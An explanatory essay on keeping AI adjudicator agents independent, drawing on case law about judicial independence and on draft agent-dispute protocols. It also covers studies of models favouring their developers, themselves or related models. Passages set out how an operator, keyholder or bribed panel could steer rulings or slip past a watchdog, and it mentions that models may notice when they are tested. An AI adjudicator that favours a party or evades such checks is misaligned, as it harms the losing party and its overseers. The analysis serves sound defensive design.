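# Designing independence for AI agents that adjudicate disputes among other agents

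## What an adjudicating agent does and what independence means

An adjudicating agent is an AI system that decides disputes between other AI agents, or between their principals, the people and organisations those agents act for. AI agents are programs that run on large language models and carry out tasks such as buying, booking or negotiating with little supervision. When a deal between two agents goes wrong, the sum at stake is often far too small for a human court, so some designers would have a third agent, the adjudicator, hear the complaint and divide the money. The adjudicator is independent if no party to the dispute, and nobody allied with a party, can reward, punish or steer it. Two companies are well placed to do so. The developer trains the underlying model, and the operator runs the adjudicator's servers, writes its instructions and controls what evidence reaches it.

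*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) is a draft protocol for disputes between agents, which no standards body has adopted. In one of its examples, a business sends its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland. The business means Portland, Oregon, but its order names no state, and the agent books a room in Portland, Maine. The agent flags the mistake, and the business pays a $25 fee to file a complaint. A panel of AI arbitrators, drawn at random from a list, hears the case. The business submits its order and the log of its agent's reasoning. The operator of the hotel's agent replies that the order set no checks that the booking could have failed. The panel finds that the order was ambiguous, that the agent chose reasonably, and that the business did want Oregon. It returns $175 to the business and leaves $75 with the hotel. The business also forfeits half its filing fee.

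The ruling in Stone's invented case is debatable, because the hotel supplied exactly the room that the other side's agent had booked and still lost 70% of the price. The hotel's owner would want to know who put those arbitrators on the list and who can remove them.

### Why the loser accepts a third

Martin Shapiro, a political scientist, built a theory of courts on the owner's problem. *Courts* (1981) starts from two people who cannot settle a conflict and ask a third for help. Shapiro found this practice in many societies and thought that courts draw their basic legitimacy from it. But the arrangement is unstable. The three people hold separate positions until the third one rules. The loser then sees two against one, and being outnumbered gives the loser no reason to accept that they were wrong.

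On Shapiro's account, much of what courts do keeps the loser from seeing it that way. The most basic device is consent, because someone who helped choose the judge and the rule has less to complain about afterwards. A middle result, such as the $175/$75 split, also helps. In larger societies, law and office replace consent. The loser did not choose the judge but accepts that whoever holds the office decides. But the judge now owes the post to someone, and the loser may suspect that this person is a friend of the other side.

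Stone Sweet's *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* presents the same contrast as two types of dispute resolution. In the consensual type, both disputants agree to delegate a particular decision, as villagers do when they take a dispute to a chief. In the compulsory type, one side can start the process against the other's will, and the original delegation remains fixed. The booking case falls somewhere between them. The business signed a document naming the list of arbitrators when it first deployed its agent, long before this dispute, and neither side chose the panel. Any trust the hotel has in the panel therefore depends on its trust in the list and whoever keeps it.

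Agent disputes differ from Shapiro's in that a human loser may refuse to comply. In the booking case, the price sits in escrow and payment software splits it once the panel has signed, so the hotel cannot refuse to pay. It can, however, stop taking bookings through the system. Shapiro's account of human courts suggests, if it carries over to agents, that an adjudicator that looks like the buyer's ally could still enforce this ruling but would lose many future disputes as hotels left.

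### Independence, impartiality, and independence from whom

Suppose a hotel chain operates the adjudicator in the booking case. The adjudicator reads the order, sees that it names no state, and awards the buyer $175, as a careful outsider might. The ruling is impartial, but the adjudicator is still dependent on the chain, which can replace it at any time with a model more likely to rule in the chain's favor.

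An adjudicator can be independent and still biased. Suppose that nobody connected with either side can influence it, but its training data held far more sellers' terms and conditions than buyers' complaints, and it interprets every vague order in the seller's favour.

The remedies also differ, and they can conflict. Cutting the tie to the hotel chain does not fix a model that has learned to favour sellers. Correcting that bias means retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and anyone with the access to do that can also steer the model.

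Canadian law makes the same distinction between impartiality and independence. It comes from *Valente v. The Queen* (1985), in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that an Ontario provincial court was independent. The Court restated its reasoning in 1997 in *Reference re Remuneration of Judges of the Provincial Court*. Impartiality is "a state of mind or attitude of the tribunal" towards the issues and parties in a particular case. Independence is the tribunal's status in relation to others, above all the government, and the objective guarantees that protect that status.

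The European Court of Human Rights separates independence and impartiality less sharply. In *Findlay v United Kingdom* (1997), it said impartiality has a subjective part, freedom from personal prejudice, and an objective part, guarantees strong enough to exclude legitimate doubt. It called objective impartiality and independence "closely linked". The hotel chain's adjudicator would surely fail the objective part, even if it ruled fairly.

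An adjudicator can be independent of some actors but not others. In Zand v. Austria (1978), included in the European Court of Human Rights' case-law digest *Independence of the justice system* (2022), the European Commission of Human Rights named two elements of independence, from the executive and from the parties. The executive matters because it usually appoints the judges. In the booking case, the parties are the business and the hotel. Stone's own firm, SwarmSync, is not a party but compiles the list of arbitrators. A random draw from that list stops both parties from choosing a friend as arbitrator, but it doesn't protect them from bias in how SwarmSync compiled the list. That matters little if SwarmSync is indifferent to who wins, but a great deal if hotels are its best customers.

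Sometimes the body that appoints an adjudicator is also an ally of one of the parties. The digest also describes Luka v. Romania (2009), in which a dismissed manager sued his company before a tribunal that included lay judges. Employers' associations and trade unions had elected the lay judges and could give them other work, and the law did not protect them from early termination. The court had no objection to lay judges as such, but it found that the manager had good grounds to doubt this tribunal's independence.

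### The legal tests

Valente made independence depend on three conditions, one of which is security of tenure. This means that a judge can lose the job only for a cause related to their capacity to do it, and only after an inquiry that gives them a full chance to respond. The court allowed tenure to last until retirement, for a fixed term or "for a specific adjudicative task", so long as the appointing authority cannot interfere at its discretion, according to a passage quoted by Alexi, a legal research company. A panel appointed to decide a dispute over one hotel booking can therefore have secure tenure.

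Financial security means that the law fixes the judge's right to a salary and the executive cannot use pay to influence the judge. Administrative independence covers only the decisions that bear directly on judging, such as which judge hears which case, when the court sits, and who directs its staff.

A judge can meet all of these conditions and still not count as an independent tribunal, because someone may control the court to which the judge belongs. The Canadian court therefore treats individual and institutional independence as separate dimensions. It also considers whether a tribunal appears independent. The test is whether a reasonable person who knows the relevant rules and their history would perceive that the objective guarantees exist, not whether the losing parties think the tribunal is independent.

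The European criteria overlap with these but came from a harder case. In *Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984), a prisoner complained about the board of visitors that had tried him for mutiny and violence and taken away 570 days of his remission. The Home Secretary, who also ran the prisons, appointed the board's unpaid members for three years at most. No rule protected them from removal, and their other duties brought them into regular contact with prison staff. The court considered the manner of appointment, the length of the term, the guarantees against outside pressure, and whether the body appeared independent.

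The court found the board independent. Appointment by a minister did not by itself show a lack of independence, since ministers appoint ordinary judges too. The Home Office could give boards guidelines but could not instruct them on how to decide. Members' three-year terms were short, but few people would take on unpaid work for longer. Prisoners might well believe that the board sided with management, but the court asked whether that belief was reasonable and held that the board's contact with officials was not enough to make it so.

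This was a lenient application of the criteria, and the European Commission of Human Rights had reached the opposite conclusion on the same facts. For an AI adjudicator, the criteria are more useful than the result, because the short terms were excused by a shortage of volunteers, and no such shortage limits how long a model can serve.

The judgment also distinguishes formal independence, which is written in the rules, from actual independence, which exists in practice. The court held that judges should in general be irremovable during their term, but that they can still be independent without a written rule if irremovability is "recognised in fact" and the other guarantees are present. Actual independence can also fall short of what the rules guarantee. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Re Provincial Court Judges* (1997) recounts a radio interview in which Alberta's premier, Ralph Klein, said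 that a judge who refused to hear cases in protest at a pay cut should be "very, very quickly fired". Such a remark can put pressure on other judges in the province without changing any rule. For this reason, cross-country studies score formal and actual independence separately. An AI adjudicator could show the same gap if its operator promised in writing never to edit its instructions but left half the staff able to edit them.

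### Putting the tests to a model

No study has yet compared independent and dependent AI adjudicators in live use, so the case for applying these tests to software rests on argument rather than direct evidence. Most of the tests can be restated as questions that a designer can answer.

| Condition for human judges | Question about an AI adjudicator |
|---|---|
| Security of tenure; length of term | Who can withdraw, retrain or swap the model, on what grounds, and can they do it while a case is open? |
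| Financial security | Does the operator's income, or the reward that trains the model, depend on which side wins? |
| Administrative independence | Who assigns the cases, sets the time and computing power for each, and decides what evidence the model receives? |
| Manner of appointment | Who put this model on the list, and does that company do business with a party? |
| Guarantees against outside pressure | Who can change the model's instructions or send it messages that the other side never sees? |
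| Appearance of independence | Would a losing principal who knew all these answers have reasonable grounds for doubt? |

The legal idea of independence fits AI adjudicators least well where it assumes a person with something to lose. Judges need secure pay and tenure because they might otherwise rule in ways that protect their income or position. A model has no salary or career to protect, but an operator can still control the rulings without threatening it. For example, an operator that dislikes the $175 ruling can run several candidate models over last year's disputes and keep the one whose rulings it prefers.

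Retraining goes further than anything a government can lawfully do to a judge, because it changes the adjudicator's inclinations while leaving it in office. Removal creates a vacancy that people notice, but a retrained model may keep its name and its place on the list, and so may a different model that the operator runs under the same name. Stone's procedure for verifying a ruling checks the arbitrator's identifier, credential dates and signature, so a substitute that signed with the same key would pass. The Canadian rule on removal for cause is also hard to apply here, because an operator has a good reason to retrain a model that keeps misreading ambiguous orders, and this repair looks the same as a reprisal to outsiders.

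Models can be copied, and the law of judges has no real counterpart to this. A party with access to the same model can privately try a thousand versions of its argument and file the one that wins most often, which steers the adjudicator without contacting it. Three copies of one model on a panel will tend to make the same mistakes. It is also unclear whether Valente's individual judge corresponds to a model version or to a single run of it. The institutional dimension is easier to apply to AI agents. A model that nobody can alter is still not an independent tribunal if the operator that feeds it evidence answers to the hotel.

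Human courts have a precedent for re-instruction. In *The Obligation to Establish and Uphold Judicial Independence under Article 19(1) TEU*, a 2024 study of European Union law, Seierstad writes that judicial independence rules out, among other things, subordination to another branch's instructions, and that individual judges need protection against undue influence even from other judges. Seierstad gives the example of Beaumartin v. France (1994), in which a court had to refer certain legal questions to the executive and accept the answer as binding. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation. In the booking case, the operator would bind the panel in the same way by adding one line to its instructions telling it to resolve any missing detail in the seller's favour.

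*Campbell and Fell* allowed guidelines but relied on the absence of instructions. That distinction is hard to maintain with a language model, because a general guideline and an order about a particular case can reach the model as text in the same place, and it may follow either. A designer can at least finalize the text before the dispute arises and publish it, so that both sides can read what the panel was told.

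## Finding who can influence an adjudicator in existing designs

A designer who wants to protect an adjudicator first needs to know who has a hold over it. An inventory of influence is a list of seven questions for finding out:

1. Who trains the model?
2. Who chooses the adjudicator for a case?
3. Who pays for it?
4. Who can replace or update it?
5. Who writes its instructions?
6. Who supplies its evidence?
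7. Who enforces its rulings?

Each answer should be the name of a company or a person, because a word like "platform" or "community" can hide a party. The designer then marks every name that belongs to a party or a party's ally. An ally is anyone who would gain if the party won or lose business by upsetting it. In the earlier example, the hotel chain that operates its own adjudicator gets three marks because it pays for the model, can replace it and writes its instructions.

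Who counts as a party depends on the dispute. SwarmSync, the firm that lists the arbitrators in Stone's protocol, is an outsider when a business has a dispute with a hotel, but it becomes a party if the business complains about something SwarmSync sold it. A designer should therefore repeat the inventory of who can influence the adjudicator for each kind of dispute it will hear. It also helps to check who takes over when something goes wrong, such as a panel missing its deadline, because emergency rules can give one person powers they don't have under the ordinary rules.

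The inventory works from written rules, so it measures formal independence only.

### A random draw from a company's list

Stone also wrote the companion drafts that define a transaction and its audit record, so SwarmSync would benefit if others adopted the set. Anyone can submit a draft of this kind to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This draft expires in March 2027.

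The protocol keeps many disputes away from arbitrators by having software settle anything it can check, such as a broken signature or an agent that exceeded the limits of its order. Arbitrators hear arguments about quality and meaning. These are common, and Stone attributes about 40% of cases at Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service, to ambiguous terms. AI panels have four hours to rule on disputes worth up to $1,000, and human panels take the larger ones.

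Each principal signs an arbitration mandate when it deploys its agent. The mandate sets the governing law, the fees, and what happens to the money if the panel misses its deadline. A principal can replace the mandate later, but transactions already under way stay under the old one, so neither side can move the case to a friendlier forum after seeing what the dispute is about. However, the mandate gives the web address of the list of arbitrators, not their names, so SwarmSync can add or drop arbitrators without asking anyone to sign again.

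For the random draw, the software computes a short fingerprint of the complaint and uses a secret key to turn it into a number that selects arbitrators from the list. Nobody without the key can predict the number, and anyone can check it afterwards. The draw is fair only if the keyholder is honest, because a dishonest one could try different wordings of a friend's complaint and tell the friend which one draws a favourable panel. Mixing in a public random number that appears only after the complaint is filed would prevent this.

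Stone concedes that a single operator could come to dominate the list, and that the draw reduces this risk without removing it. How much the draw helps depends on the operator's share of the list. The draft requires four votes out of five to override the record of a completed task. On a long list, an operator that runs 30% of the arbitrators would hold at least four seats on about 3% of panels, while one that runs 80% would do so on about 74%.

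A seller's ally needs far fewer seats. Two votes against an override are enough to leave the seller paid, and an operator with 30% of the list would hold at least two seats on 47% of panels. Because the rule requires broad agreement to refund the buyer, a small bloc of arbitrators allied with the seller can veto the refund.

Stone suggests spreading the company's list of arbitrators across operators, jurisdictions and model providers, watching for pairs who rule alike, and having an independent panel re-examine a random sample of rulings. A later version would replace the list with arbitrators who put down deposits, but Stone has postponed this until lawyers have reviewed it.

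In the cheaper tier, either side can appeal within 12 hours. The appeal fee is 1.5 times the first fee, which comes to $37.50 in the hotel booking case. Five arbitrators from a different part of the list hear the appeal, at least four must take part, and their ruling is final. The appeal protects a party from an unlucky draw of arbitrators, but much less from a biased list, because SwarmSync compiled both parts.

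The design answers some of the remaining questions better than others. Both parties supply evidence, in a file where each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later edits can be detected. A payment company such as Stripe holds the disputed money, so SwarmSync does not. Whichever side loses pays the arbitrators 2% of the transaction. An arbitrator's credential must describe where its model came from, but a developer that also supplies one of the parties can still qualify. Stone sets no rule on who writes an AI arbitrator's instructions.

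### Human judges who depend on software

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which AI agents with different owners share resources and take on jobs. The agents vote on how to divide the work, and smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) carry out their decisions. A panel made up only of humans adjudicates, and it can freeze an agent, penalise its owner and amend the constitution that governs everyone. Ruan and Zhang both work at the NetX Foundation, which is developing a blockchain and a token for economies of AI agents.

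Several rules protect this panel. It has at least five members, and Ruan and Zhang recommend seven. No member may be the sole approver of more than two decisions of the same type in a row. A member whose blockchain address is linked to an agent working on the disputed job cannot rule on it. Each member puts down a deposit that the others can take away by a two-thirds vote.

The conflict rule catches only links recorded on the blockchain. An adjudicator who advises an agent's owner for a fee, or who holds a second address under another name, would pass the check. The rule also covers only the agents doing the work, so a friend of the backer funding the job could adjudicate a dispute about whether the backer should pay.

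The emergency rule creates another way to influence a decision. If fewer than half the members are available and free of conflicts, one senior adjudicator, designated when the system is set up, may act alone. On a panel of seven, four absent or conflicted members would trigger the rule. The system logs each solo decision and requires an audit after the job, but the money may have moved by then.

Ruan and Zhang argue that bribing the panel would be unprofitable. For real use, they propose that each of seven adjudicators deposit a seventh of the job's value. An attacker needs five of them, so on a $100,000 job the bribes would have to cover about $71,000 in deposits. At the prototype's deposits, the same five would cost $62.50. Both figures assume that bribed members expect to lose their deposits. But a member loses a deposit only when two-thirds of the others agree, and five bribed members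 out of seven can block that vote. If each of them trusts the other four to do so, the bribes could be much smaller.

An automatic watchdog is a second safeguard. It raises an alert when an adjudicator approves more than 95% of requests or more than 20 in a row, and two alerts about the same person freeze the system. Because the watchdog counts approvals regardless of who benefits, an adjudicator who rejected one owner's requests and approved everyone else's could stay under both limits.

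The panel also controls its own pay. Its members authorise payments from a treasury, including their own fees, and the pseudocode lets an adjudicator's signature change the fee within fixed limits. When an owner forfeits a deposit, half of it goes into this treasury. In Ruan and Zhang's worked example, forfeited deposits bring in about $31,000 of the treasury's $51,000 monthly income, so the panel's penalties help fund its members' fees. The financial incentive is small, because adjudicators' fees total only $125 a month, or $1,250 at the highest rate the rules allow.

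Software still shapes what these human judges see. Four clerk agents, built into the system with fixed roles, register participants, run the debates, brief the voting agents on past performance and turn approved proposals into contracts. They cannot vote or hold deposits, but the design assumes they are honest, and Ruan and Zhang leave dishonest clerks for later work. The panel reads a log that it does not operate. Many of its cases come from a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with its past behaviour and freezes anything unusual, so whoever tunes the monitor has some influence over which owners come before the panel.

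Ruan and Zhang have planned simulations with up to 1,000 agents, in which a program that follows fixed rules replaces the human panel. The tests exclude corrupt human principals. The results may show whether the economy works, but they cannot show whether people on the panel would resist pressure.

### A judicial body with appellate agents

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) seeks to remedy a "logic monopoly", in which an agent plans its work, does it and then judges the result. The remedy includes a Judicial DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a court-like body whose rules and votes run on a blockchain. Appellate agents would settle contract disputes using logs signed by secure hardware. If someone contests a ruling made by AI alone, the case can go to humans. Another agent would review the arbitrators' rulings for inconsistency and conflicts of interest.

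All of these agents answer to a board made up of the NetX Foundation's directors, scientists and core team. Ruan acknowledges that board members may have a conflict of interest when a decision affects the foundation's finances, and that the framework gives them no term limits, rotation or outside body to answer to. Ruan suggests adding independent members, a duty to step aside and, eventually, elections, but the current design includes none of these.

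In an invented case showing how the Judicial DAO might work, a financial firm called GSC uses agents to settle €47.3 million in cross-border payments. One agent withholds €340,000 from a Brazilian commodities trader because of a critical 2023 news report. The trader's lawyers complain to GSC that the report is out of date. The Judicial DAO appoints a panel consisting of a GSC compliance officer, a neutral examiner chosen by NetX's own DAO, and a specialist authorised by MAS, Singapore's financial regulator. After reading the agent's reasoning log, the panel finds that the agent applied the written rule correctly but that the rule is too strict. It votes 3–0 to release the payment and recommends changing the rule.

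The ruling in the trader's favor looks fair, but GSC, the firm that received the complaint, had one of the three seats and the trader had none. In a closer case, GSC's officer would have needed to persuade only one other member.

GSC also funded the job's reward pool, 3.5% of which goes towards maintaining the Judicial DAO. The levy is due whether or not anyone complains, so it does not reward a particular ruling. But the DAO's income grows with the business that firms like GSC bring, while a trader who appears once adds almost nothing to it.

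The table gives the inventory for the three designs. The first column is based on the hotel booking dispute, and the last is based on the trader's complaint against GSC.

| Question | Stone's AI panels | Ruan and Zhang's human panel | Ruan's Judicial DAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trains the model? | Open: any developer, even a party's supplier | Humans decide; the design trusts its clerk agents | Open: NetX's board sets standards for certifying agents |
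| Who chooses the adjudicator? | Possible ally: SwarmSync keeps the list, then a random draw | Open: members register with a deposit; those with recorded links step aside | Party: GSC's officer holds one of three seats |
| Who pays? | Party: the loser, at the same rate for either side | Parties: fees and forfeited deposits, through a treasury | Party: a levy on the job that GSC funded |
| Who can replace or update it? | Possible ally: SwarmSync, or whoever runs the model | Outsiders: two-thirds of the other members | Possible ally: NetX's board |
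| Who writes its instructions? | Open | Outsiders: the panel can amend the constitution | Possible ally: NetX's board approves rule changes |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Parties, in a file that reveals later edits | Open: whoever runs the log and the monitor | Possible ally: logs on NetX's blockchain |
| Who enforces the ruling? | Outsider: a payment company | Outsider: smart contracts | Possible ally: smart contracts on NetX's blockchain |

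NetX appears in five of the seven rows of the last column. It is not a party to the trader's complaint and may have no wish to favour GSC. But GSC is a paying customer of NetX, and a company with that many ways to influence the adjudicator could bias a ruling on its own. A designer who checks each safeguard separately can easily miss repeated names like this.

### Giving the register to someone else

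If the company that keeps the list is the weak point, someone with no business in the market could keep it instead. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose this for a register of agents. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) puts each AI system on an independent legal registry that ties it to a responsible person or company. Legal documents that software can read stay attached to the agent, and AULA checks the agent's acts against them as they happen. They argue that a company's own controls can limit what its agent reaches but cannot settle the legal authority under which the agent acts.

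AULA and Stone's panels have much the same need for independence, although AULA rules on an act when it takes place and the panels rule after something has gone wrong. If AULA wrongly blocks a sale, the seller loses the money, just as they would if an arbitrator had ordered a refund.

Blycha and colleagues give government a role in the registry, which would separate it from the companies that deploy agents. They list how to govern the registry and the control plane (the software layer that directs the rest) among their open questions. But public departments also deploy automated systems. When a citizen or supplier disputes what one of these systems did, a registry that answers to a minister would be headed by an ally of one of the parties. The European rule that a tribunal must be independent of the executive exists for disputes like this.

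*Governance by Design* (2026) proposes that the OpenClaw Foundation host an arbitration system with jurors who put down deposits, a route for appeals, a register of precedents and a human panel for escalated cases. OpenClaw is a framework for running AI agents, so the foundation would be reasonably neutral in a dispute over a late delivery, but it would have a direct interest in a dispute about a fault in OpenClaw's software. The proposal also gives people with larger deposits more votes on the foundation's major decisions. If those votes extended to the arbitration rules, a company with many disputes could buy influence over the rules without approaching any juror.

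### Channels closed and left open

The designs protect best against a party that acts after the dispute has begun. Under Stone's rules, the hotel cannot pick the panel, switch to another forum, alter the record unnoticed or refuse to hand over the refund. Random draws, signed records and escrow block these moves, and outsiders can check most of these safeguards with a calculation.

The designs do much less about influence that a party acquires beforehand. A hotel chain could run its own arbitrators and eventually get them onto SwarmSync's list. Stone recommends a variety of operators but does not bar one that has ties to a party. Every draw and signature would still be valid. A signature proves that a record has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the right people were on the list or that a model received neutral instructions.

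Ruan and Zhang avoid the questions about the adjudicator's training and instructions by using human judges. Human judges are harder to justify for a dispute over a $250 hotel booking. Stone's minimum fee for a human panel is $50, twice what the business paid for an AI panel, and human panels have a full day to rule, compared with four hours for AI panels. AI adjudicators are most useful in small disputes, which are also where the first, fourth and fifth rows of the table matter most.

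Stone's credential for arbitrators would be a practical place to start filling in those rows, because it already has to describe the model's origin. It could also identify the exact version, include a fingerprint of the instructions and name the operator's largest customers. A hotel that lost a dispute could then check whether the model had changed since the booking and whether the other side was one of those customers. The hotel would still have to accept somebody's choice of which developers' models belong on the list.

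## Choosing who builds and runs the adjudicating model

Suppose the agent that booked the wrong Portland runs on one of OpenAI's GPT models. The cheapest way to get an arbitrator is to run the same model again and tell it to be neutral. The new copy has no instructions to get the buyer a good deal and no memory of the booking, but it keeps everything the model learned in training, including whatever made Maine look like a sensible guess. If the copy would have made the same booking, it will probably excuse the mistake.

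A different OpenAI model would not share every mistake. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a study of AI judges that check one another's work, gives a rough idea of how much a second model helps. When a question came with a misleading appeal to authority, a model from Alibaba's Qwen family was right 66.5% of the time, and a second check within the same family raised this to 74%. A checker from another family did better on three of the study's four biases, though the best checker varied by bias. OpenAI would still control both models and could retrain either.

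If the arbitrator comes from another developer, such as Google, OpenAI has no part in the ruling. This matters most when OpenAI has its own stake in the dispute, for example if the business blames the booking on a fault in OpenAI's model. But the hotel chain could still operate the arbitrator.

The widest separation also requires an operator and a principal with no tie to any party. The principal is whoever the adjudicator works for, such as a trade body that commissions it. An independent operator is hard to arrange with a closed model, because the developer usually runs it on its own servers or a partner's, which keeps the developer involved in running the adjudicator. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, lets an outsider run the adjudicator without the developer's help.

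None of these steps removes any bias the chosen model acquired in training. How much separation is worthwhile depends on how strongly models favour the companies that made them and text that they or related models wrote.

### How models treat their own developers

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down their own developers' controversies. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 prompt templates ranged from a plain request for a summary to questions about whether a customer should boycott the company or a regulator should step in. A grader model scored each answer from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness, and the average was the answer's favourability score. Finke and Casper registered their hypotheses and method before running the experiment.

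Comparing raw averages would mislead, because some stories are worse than others and some models are kinder to everybody. The study therefore used a regression:

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

Y is the score of one answer and μ is the overall average. The terms α, β, γ and ν adjust for the model that answered, the story, the grader and the template, and ε is the unexplained part. χ equals ½ when the story is about the model's own company and −½ when it is about another. θ, the partiality term, measures how much more favourably a company's models discuss that company than the other terms would predict. A θ of 1 would mean that models are wholly favourable to their own company and wholly unfavourable to the rest. To test whether chance could produce the values they found, Finke and Casper shuffled the unexplained parts of comparable scores a million times and re-estimated θ each time.

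| Company | Partiality (θ) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, and there is none for Alibaba, Meta or Google. The estimated partiality is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice a bias that small in a single answer, but an adjudicator would bring it to every case, and it could decide the close ones. At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least partial. Finke and Casper think this could be real progress, a sign that newer models more often realise they are being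 tested, or a coincidence.

Some of the partiality took the form of doubt. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. An adjudicator that did this could be polite to both sides and still discount evidence against its developer. Anthropic's newer models also sometimes disclosed who had made them and told the user to take that into account. One cited the conflict of interest in declining to say whether the user should boycott Anthropic. This behavior resembles a judge's recusal, but it was too rare for a designer to rely on.

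These were conversations about news, so applying the result to rulings is an inference. The result supports barring a developer's models from cases in which that developer has a stake. It provides little evidence about whether a GPT model would favour a hotel merely because the hotel's agent also runs on GPT.

The study also found no detectable bias towards their own company among the graders, which came from the same seven companies, with estimates between −0.005 and 0.016. These estimates measure whether graders scored answers differently when the story was about their own company, which the grading prompt named. The graders did not know which model had written each answer, and Finke and Casper suggest that a biased grader would have had to guess the author from the text. But the estimates don't measure bias towards an answer's author, so they don't show that hiding the author prevents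 bias. They do suggest that a model marking against a written rubric may be less biased than one giving its opinion, which is encouraging for an adjudicator with precise criteria. Even this inference is uncertain, because the graders scored how favourable an answer was to the company, and a grader biased towards its own company had no obvious reason to raise or lower that score.

### Self-preference and plain error

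Most disputes won't involve an AI developer. But the hotel and the business will still send filings that their agents wrote, and the adjudicator may run on the same model as one of those agents. It could then favor that agent's filing because of self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, more highly than it deserves.

A 2024 study by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng made self-preference in models widely known. It had models compare summaries of news articles and found that they could recognise their own summaries and tended to prefer them, and that better recognition went with stronger preference. Early tests of this kind could mistake good judgment for bias, because a model that writes better summaries ought to prefer its own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with scores from outside judges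 and counting only the excess as bias. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that people can also make the opposite mistake, deploying a biased judge because they take its ability for objectivity.

That correction doesn't account for plain error. A model that got a question wrong may vote for its own answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They took questions on which a judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a third model and measured again. If the judge is just as likely to vote for the third model's answer, the cause is error rather than bias toward its own work.

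Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the 2024 summary experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 showed no self-preference beyond the control. Both were more likely to back a poor summary when another model had written it. Self-preference remained in some cases. For example, on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B was 23 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's.

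*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges favoured their own family in tests of four older families of open-weight models, although no judge saw its own answers. When different judges assessed the same answers, each family got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The more obvious measure, which compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, makes strong families look biased. It showed a lean of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, a weaker family.

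Much of this lean was associated with familiarity. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, token by token, and accounting for predictability cut the estimated effect by 61%, though this is a correlation and predictability may not be the cause. The judges also picked a different winner on 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A designer should run each case in both orders before putting much effort into removing a few points of family lean.

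The evidence on whether newer models favour their own families is mixed. In *UXBench* (2026), a test of AI assistants, GPT-5.2 preferred GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.5 to strong rivals in 76% to 83% of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro also favoured itself heavily, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked the Claude family down. These are raw win rates, so they have the weakness that Roytburg and Awuni set out to correct. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 graded explanations of how neural networks work and showed no consistent preference for their own families.

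### Agents that learned from the adjudicator

A party's agent can share the adjudicator's habits even if different companies built them. Developers often train smaller models on text that a larger one produced, and the larger model may later judge the smaller one's work. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*.

Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The large models, or teachers, then judged contests between the small ones, their students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate when its own teacher judges exceeds its average win rate under both teachers in the pair, averaged over the two students. If each student wins 62% of the time when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other does, its average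 is 50% and the score is 24%.

The score fell as the link between the judge and the author of the training text weakened, for example with GPT and Gemini as the judges and Mistral 7B as the student.

| How the author of the training text was related to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| It was the judge itself | 23.6% |
| It had learned from the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
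| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The second row should worry a designer most, because the preference remained almost intact even though the student learned from a model that had itself learned from the judge. The effect isn't universal. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no preference for their students when Li and colleagues paired them. But the score rose steadily with the share of machine-written text in the training data, and no safe threshold appeared.

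Leakage was smallest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and other matters of taste. Disputes will tend to be the kind of question where leakage is larger, since Stone's arbitrators hear only what software cannot check.

These models are old and the students were small, so the exact figures may not hold today, but the ordering is still useful to a designer. Switching to an adjudicator from a different developer helps less than it seems to if the buyer's agent was trained on the new adjudicator's output. The arbitrator's credential would not show this if it named only the developer, or if it described the origin of the arbitrator but not of the parties' agents. Most developers don't publish their training data, so the designer may have to ask them for a signed statement about which models' output went into it.

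### Replacing a judge from the same company

The most direct check is to replace the judge that comes from the same company as the model being tested and see whether the verdicts change. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) did this in *AURA-Eval*, for a benchmark that tests whether agents notice risks before they act. A panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro decided by majority whether each action was safe. Four of the tested models came from the same companies as the judges. For each of these, Shang and colleagues replaced that company's judge with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and reran the judging.

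The share of actions that the panel called safe moved by at most 2.0 percentage points, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. In the main results, the smallest gap between a leading model and a general open-weight one was 12.9 points. This suggests that one member's tie to a party's model does little harm if the adjudicator is a panel from three developers.

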